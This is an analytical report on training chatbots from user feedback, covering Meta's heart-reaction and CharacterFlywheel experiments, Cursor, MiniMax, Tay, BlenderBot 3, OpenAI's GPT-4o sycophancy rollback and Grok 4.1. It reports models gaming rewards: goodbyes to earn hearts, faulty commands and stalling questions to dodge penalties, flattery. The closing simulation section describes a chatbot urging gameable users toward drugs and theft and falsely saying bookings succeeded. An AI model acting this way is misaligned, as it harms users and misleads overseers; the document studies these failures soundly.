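Han and colleagues combined P[Love], which reflected users' reactions, with two annotator-trained reward models that reflected the developers' standards. The helpfulness model learned from preference pairs covering conversation, instructions and reasoning. The safety model learned from pairs in which expert annotators had judged replies to prompts with harmful intent.

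The chatbot was a larger Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training moved the chatbot towards that reply, with the usual penalty for drift. The team made three versions that differed only in the weight on Love, which was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Adding Love brought the total above one, so its share was about 9 per cent in the moderate version and 23 per cent in the aggressive one.

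Each of the three reward models scored replies to a different set of prompts. The safety model was used on adversarial prompts, the helpfulness model on instruction and reasoning prompts, and the Love model, P[Love], on ordinary user messages. So the safety model apparently did not score replies to everyday messages, and could influence them only indirectly, because the same weights produce all the chatbot's replies. Adding a safety score to each reply's approval score, as in the example of the man who wanted agreement that his wife deserved contempt, would give the experts' rules more influence.

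### What happened when users met the new versions

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table shows the live counts alongside scores that the researchers calculated on fixed test prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (live) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
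| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score (test prompts) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (test prompts) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals (test prompts) | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent in the moderate version and 28 per cent in the aggressive one. These reactions are rare, so the 28 per cent rise took them from 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The reported 95 per cent interval is 187 to 374 extra love reactions per million messages for the aggressive version and 7 to 187 for the moderate one.

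Those intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and one user who often gives hearts may account for dozens of them. The larger increase would very likely still be statistically significant if calculated by user, but the smaller one (*p* = 0.034) might not be.

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both Love-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to bring conversations to a close.

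This is reward hacking. It arose because people often send a heart as they leave, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to receive one. P[Love] learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, then did so again after each new message. The researchers report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but that seems generous. Most of the rise in "bye" was already present in that version, and in one sample it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

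The farewells can't explain much of the increase in hearts, though. The aggressive version wrote about 20,800 more messages with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each of them had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would have brought in only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which some users may have liked. Even if a developer removed every needless goodbye, training would still have made the chatbot warmer, because warm replies get hearts.

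### Were helpfulness and safety maintained?

The results only partly support the claim, made in the paper's introduction and conclusion, that training on user reactions maintained helpfulness and safety. The researchers report that helpfulness scores fell by about 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one, and they describe this loss as a trade-off that seems unavoidable.

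A percentage change in a reward score is hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the preferences unchanged but shrink the 16 per cent fall to about 2 per cent. The difference between scores is more informative. If the published scores are on the scale used in training, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time (σ(0.25) ≈ 0.56), and to the moderate version's about 52 per cent of the time. These estimates are rough because they assume the same gap on every prompt, but they suggest a small loss in the moderate version and a noticeable one in the aggressive version.

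On adversarial prompts, the Love-trained versions gave 13 or 14 more unsafe replies per thousand than the baseline. The paper reports no margin of error. The moderate version did no better than the aggressive one, so either the difference is partly noise or even a small weight on Love makes replies less safe. These are all test scores. The A/B results cover only hearts and reply style, so they don't show whether the people who got friendlier answers also got worse ones.

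The conflict is clearest in refusals. Users rarely send a heart when a chatbot declines a request, even if it was right to decline, so P[Love] gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They then gave up on heavy filtering, partly to avoid introducing new biases, and relied on the safety reward instead.

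That was a reasonable choice, because filtering could hardly have solved the problem. Deleting the hearts people gave to harmful replies doesn't add any to good refusals. But the choice left the safety reward, which had its own prompts, to make up for a fault in P[Love]. The moderate version refused slightly less often overall, which reduced false refusals but let a few more harmful replies through.

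P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, although users sometimes sent hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. The team concluded that the score was probably useful only for tone and style. For future work, they suggest counting it only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would permit a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in answer to "hello".

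### CharacterFlywheel: 15 generations of AI characters

Nie and colleagues had a more openly commercial aim. Their system produced 15 generations of models between early 2024 and the spring of 2025, all from Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went out to users. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each of those eight against the model it was to replace, typically with 10 per cent of traffic for each model.

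The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at least once. Depth excludes people who never used them, so it can rise even when nobody chats more. Suppose nine people send ten messages each and a tenth person sends 110, so depth is 20. If a new model drives away five of the light users, depth rises to 30, although total messages fall from 200 to 150. Breadth would also fall, so a developer needs both measures.

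The last two columns of the table below show how often Meta's reward models rated a new model's replies above its predecessor's, on conversations from users and on conversations from inside the company.

| Model | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user conversations | Reward-model win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
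| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight models as improvements on both measures, with best gains of 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The detailed results show only six, because V8's breadth and V12's depth fell, and only four have clear gains on both after accounting for the margins of error. The two best gains came from different models, V14 and V13.

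These gains can't be credited to users' reactions, because the main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. New features also contributed. The paper attributes all of V9's 1.7 per cent gain in breadth to letting its characters make pictures on request. V10's characters could also send pictures unprompted, which the researchers call the main driver of V10's engagement.

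The study gives good evidence that feedback must be collected continually. Before training on a new batch of annotators' judgements, a preference model typically agreed with 55 to 60 per cent of those about finished conversations and little more than half of those about live ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The model did much better after training on the batch. In another A/B test, Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier models. The newer prompts produced 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth.

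### Four biases and a failed model

The team built user-signal models to predict five kinds of behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, sending a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing feedback. They kept the two most reliable predictions, continuing and thumbs-up. In a small study, both largely matched the annotators' preferences between models. But the team found four biases that made user-signal models easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

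Two of the biases come from when users react. If a character asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, users tend to reward only the answer, so the model learns to favor long answers over the questions that would have improved them. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and good-nights are common. The model then rewards flattery and farewells, just as P[Love] did. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

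The other two come from the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. A character might then raise its score by turning an ordinary chat romantic. The models also put too much weight on the user's mood in earlier turns. A happy user will reward a mediocre reply, and an angry one may ignore a good apology.

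In all four cases, the platform attributes a user's reaction to one reply, even though something else helped cause the reaction. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because each new thumbs-up given at bedtime, for example, has the same bias as the earlier ones.

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of V12, which Meta released in November 2024. The reward model for user conversations rated V12's replies better 70.7 per cent of the time, the highest figure for any version, but the one for internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. Real users sent fewer messages than before. The researchers concluded that training had led V12 to produce kinds of replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably.

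They responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65 per cent, and ideally around 60. They write that later models kept to it, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user conversations, and it also had the largest gain in breadth of any model. The threshold was drawn from eight models, so it could not be precise. The gap between the two reward models looks like a better warning sign, as it was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14.

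V12 is also weaker evidence against user signals than it first appears. The paper doesn't say that V12's reward included user-signal models, and the reward model that went wrong had learned from annotators. The failure is a reason not to optimise too hard against any reward model, whoever supplied the judgements it learned from.

Some unwanted behaviour does not come from the reward. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that emojis could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

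The team settled on a limited use for reactions, as part of rejection sampling. A model writes several candidate replies to a recent user message. The reward model scores them, with the predicted reactions as additional scores, and the best candidate goes into the training set if it passes a threshold. The next generation of the chatbot then learns to imitate the selected replies.

### Two places for the same signal

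Despite their different descriptions, both designs had a chatbot write several replies and trained it on the best one. In Han and colleagues' work on Meta AI, P[Love] determined the best reply for a whole class of prompts, and the chatbot repeated the cycle over some 10,000 training steps, so a small bias toward goodbyes could grow. In CharacterFlywheel, predicted reactions only adjusted a ranking based mainly on annotators' preferences, and the team checked the outcome before each new generation of the chatbot.

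The second design is safer against the hacking that both teams saw, but it makes the users' contribution nearly impossible to measure. Han and colleagues changed only one weight, so the extra hearts and extra goodbyes must come from P[Love]. Nie and colleagues changed the data, the training method and the features from one model to the next, and they report no A/B test with and without the user-signal scores. Those scores may have added little, since they largely agreed with the annotators.

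Annotators in CharacterFlywheel mainly judged which reply was more engaging, so they gave a cleaner measure of the company's goal and did not represent the public interest either. Meta handled safety separately, with filters on training data, classifiers that block messages, and adversarial testing before release. The paper's table of results by version tracks false refusals and preachy replies but not safety violations, so readers can see that the characters refused less but not which requests they agreed to.

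The characters also became better at following their descriptions, with violations of their instructions falling from 26.6 per cent in V2 to 5.8 per cent in V8. This is plainly good for most characters, but it makes the user's task harder when the character is a parent whose description says that he will never accept a gay child, like the one Minion's users argued with.

### Other developers' trials in 2026

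Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, retrains its coding model far more often than Meta did. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The new version was also 10.3 per cent faster, which may partly explain the fall in dissatisfied messages.

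The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues that real user feedback carries less risk of reward hacking than a reward model does. Cursor's experience suggests that the risk remains but takes a different form. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model had issued a faulty command, so the model learned to issue faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

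Meta's thumbs data had the opposite bias, towards too few clarifying questions. Both biases depend on which moments the company chose to score, so neither is strong evidence of how many questions users want.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes reward hacking easier to catch, because people with work to do complain when the model cheats. That is plausible for programmers, who can see whether the code runs. A lonely person chatting with a flattering companion chatbot has no comparable test and may not want one.

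MiniMax, whose Talkie app was one of the two platforms in the Minion study, reached a similar view to Nie and colleagues. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that training on raw signals made its role-play models drift towards controversial, clickbait-like content or bland, average taste. The company now has a large team of annotators stand in for users by chatting in the live product. It filters their signals for known biases, discards any that favour low-quality replies, and stops training early because the models tend to overfit by the second pass through the data.

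Two of MiniMax's observations complicate Meta's measures. Its users press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want the moment to be perfect, so asking for a new reply doesn't necessarily mean the old one was bad. MiniMax also found that the duration of a conversation predicted satisfaction better than the number of turns. It gives no A/B figures for its method. It had come to distrust A/B tests, partly because long-standing users sometimes rejected a better model when a familiar character suddenly sounded different.

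The company also has its own idea of misalignment, which includes a character breaking role or forgetting the plot. By that standard, a chauvinist character is well aligned if it stays convincingly chauvinist. The annotators at Meta and MiniMax make user feedback less noisy, but they do not supply the moral principles that Fan and colleagues wanted from experts.

### What hearts and message counts leave out

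The woman whose companion told her that he didn't have to listen to her might reply angrily within ten minutes. A model that predicts whether users continue the conversation would then count the insult as a success. Arguing for an hour would add to depth, and returning the next evening to try again would add to breadth. Nie and colleagues tried five signals, and the two closest to a complaint, the thumbs-down and written feedback, were among those they dropped. Their annotators might well have marked the insult down, but her behaviour would have counted in its favour.

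Reactions and message counts show that something held a user's attention or pleased them for a moment, but not what the user would want on reflection. A preference for cheerful replies is also not yet the kind of value that the questionnaire in the study of the chatbot Day tried to measure, because someone can enjoy warmth and still think honesty matters more.

Another weakness of A/B tests is that a new model can change what people ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90 per cent of routine requests, but one more often writes an excellent draft, and users who get one come back with a harder request. In the second round, the better model receives 80 hard requests and ten routine ones, while the weaker model receives ten hard and 80 routine. The better model succeeds with 70 per cent of hard requests and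 the weaker one with 30 per cent. Yet the weaker model has the higher success rate over both rounds, 86.7 per cent against 81.1, and would win the A/B test.

The same effect could favour a chatbot trained to earn hearts. If its tone leads people to seek companionship and ask fewer difficult questions, it will get more hearts per message even if none of its answers has improved. Han and colleagues' breakdown by type of conversation partly addresses this problem, because it shows hearts increasing within the emotional categories. Li recommends that developers also publish how the mix of requests changed, which would show how much of a gain came from better replies rather than easier or warmer conversations.

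There is some direct evidence that users can approve of conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* looked for Claude conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This doesn't show that users preferred the risky reply to a better one, since they rated the only conversation they had, and people looking for reassurance may simply be pleased to get it. But a reward based on those ratings would still encourage such conversations.

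The harm may also appear only after the user has rated the conversation. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and later regretted it, often complaining that "it wasn't me". Others adopted a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed, and most of them expressed no regret. A thumbs-up at the end of the conversation would miss the regret, and even a later survey would miss people who still believed what they had been told. But a survey would catch more than a heart reaction does, and a company could send one to a random sample of users a week or a month after an update. Neither Meta study reports doing this.

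## Incidents: chatbots that learned from the public

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Researchers still cite Tay as a warning about letting the public teach a chatbot. Meta and OpenAI later trained chatbots on public reactions with much more preparation. Their experience is easier to learn from because both companies published some information about how the training worked.

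### What Microsoft explained about Tay

In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft Research, wrote that the developers had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested Tay. He attributed the chatbot's behaviour to a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability, which he did not name. He had expected the AI to improve as it interacted with more people, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Neither account describes how Tay learned from users.

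*Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016), an article in the student newspaper The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, offers the explanation that people tweeted "repeat after me" and Tay repeated what followed. The article says Microsoft discovered this, but Lee's post doesn't mention it. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted users and then began producing charged messages of its own.

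If Tay was only repeating what users told it to say, it did not need to learn anything, and Microsoft could have fixed the problem by removing one command. The later messages suggest that something else was wrong too, but Tay may not have learned them from users, since a chatbot can produce insults that no user has taught it. Tay is therefore good evidence that some people will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains on their feedback.

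### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had Tay in mind when they described Meta's plan to learn from the public in *BlenderBot 3*. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States, who could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. The company trained on the results in large batches instead of updating the model during conversations, which gave the researchers time to remove bad data before it could affect anyone.

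*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. In roughly a quarter of them, a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages. But users in these hostile conversations often rated replies sensibly: crowdworkers judged 81 per cent of the replies those users had liked to be good, compared with 92 per cent in ordinary conversations. Discarding every hostile conversation would therefore have lost a lot of usable feedback.

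*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looks for a way to discount hostile users. Its most successful method splits the labelled messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one part, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the method discards everything from that user. For the remaining users, it drops only the individual labels that disagree.

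The researchers tested this on messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe, which they divided among imaginary users. With honest users only, the final classifier had an error rate of 4 per cent. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, the error rate was 31 per cent without the method and 12 per cent with it. Knowing exactly which data came from trolls would have reduced it to 8 per cent.

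The method failed against "gaslight trolls", who supply only subtle abuse and always label it safe. It raised the error rate to 28 per cent, from 21 per cent with ordinary training. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, so the classifier had little basis for rejecting the trolls' labels.

The method may also mistake honest users for trolls, because it treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith. The experiment could not measure this risk, since every message in it had a correct label. If 40 users in 100 regularly flag sexist remarks that the other 60 accept, the classifier will probably learn the majority's view, and the method may then discard the 40 as trolls.

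For BlenderBot 3x, the next version, Xu and colleagues removed suspicious users' ratings from a set of 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the set from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. A reward model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8 per cent, and adding the public's ratings raised that only to 89.2. The test favours the crowdworkers, because it counted an answer as correct if it matched a label that three crowdworkers had agreed on.

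In experiments with a smaller version of the chatbot, Xu and colleagues found that training directly on the thumbs ratings brought no significant gain. Training on labels that a reward model gave to all the chatbot's past replies worked much better. The share of new replies that the reward model considered good rose from 83.3 to 90.4 per cent, but the chatbot's safety score in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. To correct this, the researchers wrote templates for changing the subject, trained the chatbot to use them in unsafe conversations and penalised it for using them in safe ones. The safety score rose to 99.6 per cent, and the reward model's measure of quality did not fall.

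### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025, even though the users who rated ChatGPT's replies were, as far as anyone knows, sincere and not trolls. The company described what happened in two posts: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the rollback, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs ratings, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that one candidate, called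 HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI normally reviews a candidate in four ways. It runs offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, and experienced model designers chat with the candidate to see how it feels, which staff call a "vibe check". Safety tests can block a release, but they mostly check whether the model helps malicious users. An A/B test measures ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users. The offline tests and the A/B test of this update generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

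The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledges more serious faults, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began the rollback on Monday. By Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman had announced that the rollback was complete for free users.

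The rollback may have solved less than OpenAI implied. The company's first post describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, from late March. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

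### Why the ratings prevailed over the testers

In deciding to launch, OpenAI weighed favourable figures from users against an impression that a few experts could not quantify. The case for launching seemed reasonable. Testers' tastes differ from users', and a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI also says that the testers' concerns were mainly about tone and style.

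However, the favourable figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, which were also one of the A/B test's measures, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the test. The testers' impressions were imprecise, but they did not depend on the reward that might have caused the problem. When a new reward and a release test both measure users' approval, agreement between them should not count as independent confirmation.

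OpenAI's Model Spec also supported the testers. It already stated, as Fortune quotes it, that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". But none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, so a model could break this rule and still pass them all. OpenAI was studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Even a rough version would have helped. Staff could have described a few dozen bad plans to the old and new models and counted how often each model praised the plans.

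The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if colleagues discussed the problem without recording it in the formal review. If so, the company failed mainly in how it weighed a known concern, and a better test would have helped mainly by giving the testers a number to present alongside the A/B results.

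Users as well as experts exposed the fault. Ratings in the A/B test favoured the update, but users criticised it in written complaints after release. Users may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many replies, which fits the explanation in OpenAI's first post that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. However, the complaints came from the most vocal users, and OpenAI has not reported what share of all users disliked the new version. The rollback was justified even if most users liked the update, because the behaviour broke the company's own rules and could cause harm.

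### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

The 2 May post mixes facts about the company's decisions with guesses about what happened during training. The table separates the two and lists the evidence that would settle each point.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI states it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | As a fact | Training records |
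| No release test tracked sycophancy | As a fact | A list of the release tests |
| The changes together tipped the model into sycophancy | As an "early assessment" | Versions trained with one change left out at a time |
| The changes weakened the main reward signal | As a belief | The weight and score of each reward during training |
| User feedback amplified the shift | As likely | The same update trained without the thumbs reward |
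| Memory makes sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect | The same model with memory on and off for many users |

OpenAI's report is more convincing about the company's own conduct than about the cause of the problem. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it had launched the update despite testers' doubts, and other people could check the dates of the release and rollback. But it published its explanation of the cause four days after starting the rollback and gave no A/B figures, reward weights or sycophancy scores for the update. Meta's researchers, by contrast, published the weights they had put on hearts and trained otherwise identical versions for comparison. Without such a comparison of OpenAI's update, outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs reward was the main cause or one of several small ones.

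Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported that the sycophancy seemed to come from the thumbs buttons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced it to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Their claim is stronger than anything in the company's posts, and it makes user approval the most likely main cause. But their account doesn't include a training comparison either, and some of their sources spoke anonymously.

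The "new" reward may not have been OpenAI's first use of user feedback. The company's first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching its models to apply the Model Spec, while the second describes an additional reward introduced in April. Perhaps the company had previously used ratings in another way, such as to select training examples. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's notes on a Wall Street Journal article of the same name, provides more evidence of earlier use. The notes quote the Journal as reporting that GPT-4o had learned from comparisons in which users picked the better of two replies, and that ChatGPT showed millions of these comparisons a day. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

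This is a second-hand report based on unnamed sources. If it is correct, users' preferences had been shaping GPT-4o well before the April update, which would help explain why the March version was sycophantic too. It would also mean that removing the new reward could not have fully fixed the problem.

People also tend to overstate the role of memory. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it found no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments have tested for one directly.

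### Sycophancy tests and release decisions since then

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates. In its first post, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI didn't promise in either post to stop training on ratings, and in the second it described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful.

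Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The rule against sycophancy, which had existed only in the specification, could now counterbalance users' approval. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones.

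These are large improvements, but OpenAI does not say in the card whether the same method scored the test and supplied the training reward. If so, the model may partly have learned just to score well by that method. The live figures are somewhat more reassuring because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI calls them preliminary.

GPT-5 also uses signals from users in a new way. A router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer, and OpenAI continually trains it on signals that include users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. Users' reactions therefore have a limited direct effect, because the router chooses between models and doesn't change what either has learned to say.

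In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for a related danger, emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the tests and the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant gave an acceptable reply 94.5 per cent of the time in deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, down from 98.6 per cent for the October version of its predecessor. On conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the score fell from 94.4 to 88.3 per cent.

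OpenAI called both declines slight and released the model, but they meant that the failure rate roughly quadrupled on the first test and doubled on the second. The company had some grounds for going ahead. The new model still did far better than the August version, and live measurements suggested a small improvement on mental health, although they also suggested a decline on emotional reliance. Both live results had low statistical confidence. As this release shows, adding a test to the review does not settle how bad a result must be to stop a launch. But outsiders could see the figures and question the decision, which they could not do in April. The addendum gives no sycophancy score, so they could not check whether the progress reported for GPT-5 had lasted.

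Commercial pressure worked against the safety changes. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with people. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a surge of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Altman's memo referred to user signals like those that had made GPT-4o popular, according to the Journal passage that ziyunli quotes.

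xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, faced a similar choice with a sycophancy test already in place. In the first half of November 2025, it quietly gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users. In blind comparisons on live traffic, people preferred the new model to the old one 64.78 per cent of the time. xAI released two versions, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. But The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports, from the company's own figures, that the sycophancy score had risen from 0.07 to 0.19 in the reasoning version. Gizmodo gives 0.23 for the other version.

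Ordinary safety tests would not have caught this tendency to agree with users. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the two versions answered only 7 and 5 per cent of requests that broke the company's safety policy, but a model can refuse harmful requests and still tell other users that they are right.

The rise in sycophancy may not have come from users' ratings. xAI says it used advanced reasoning models during training to judge replies on qualities that have no checkable answer. Model judges can also reward agreeable answers, so a developer that replaces users' ratings with them would still need to test for flattery.

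## Stress tests: manipulation, poisoned feedback and feedback loops

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users so openly that people complained within days. A chatbot that misbehaved with only one user in 50 would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that training on user feedback can produce such a chatbot. Other researchers have studied users who give false feedback on purpose, and chatbots that may gradually change the opinions of the people who rate them.

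### Learning which users reward harm

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. They used language models to play users who were confiding in a therapy chatbot, making a booking, asking for advice about a risky decision, or discussing politics. A model also rated each conversation from 1 to 10, as the user might have. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the chatbot with KTO, and collected new conversations with the updated version.

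At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging people to gamble, steal or take drugs. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give the chatbot lower ratings for mentioning it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

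Many real users would not reward such behaviour, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The chatbot received notes describing the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice.

To see why, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7.

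| What the chatbot does | Average rating if 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 6.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 7.04 |

Selective encouragement earns the highest average rating, but it beats honest advice by only 0.12 points, which an A/B test would barely detect. With gameable users, the advantage is six points per conversation. Training can learn from that difference because it focuses on extreme ratings. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve gameable users, and only the ten highest-rated conversations count as thumbs-up, which could easily include one with a harmful reply rated 9.

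A chatbot can learn to target gameable users from almost any clue that distinguishes them. In one variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. In another, both types began with identical notes and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Hiding users' profiles from the model therefore gives limited protection. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person judging it and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

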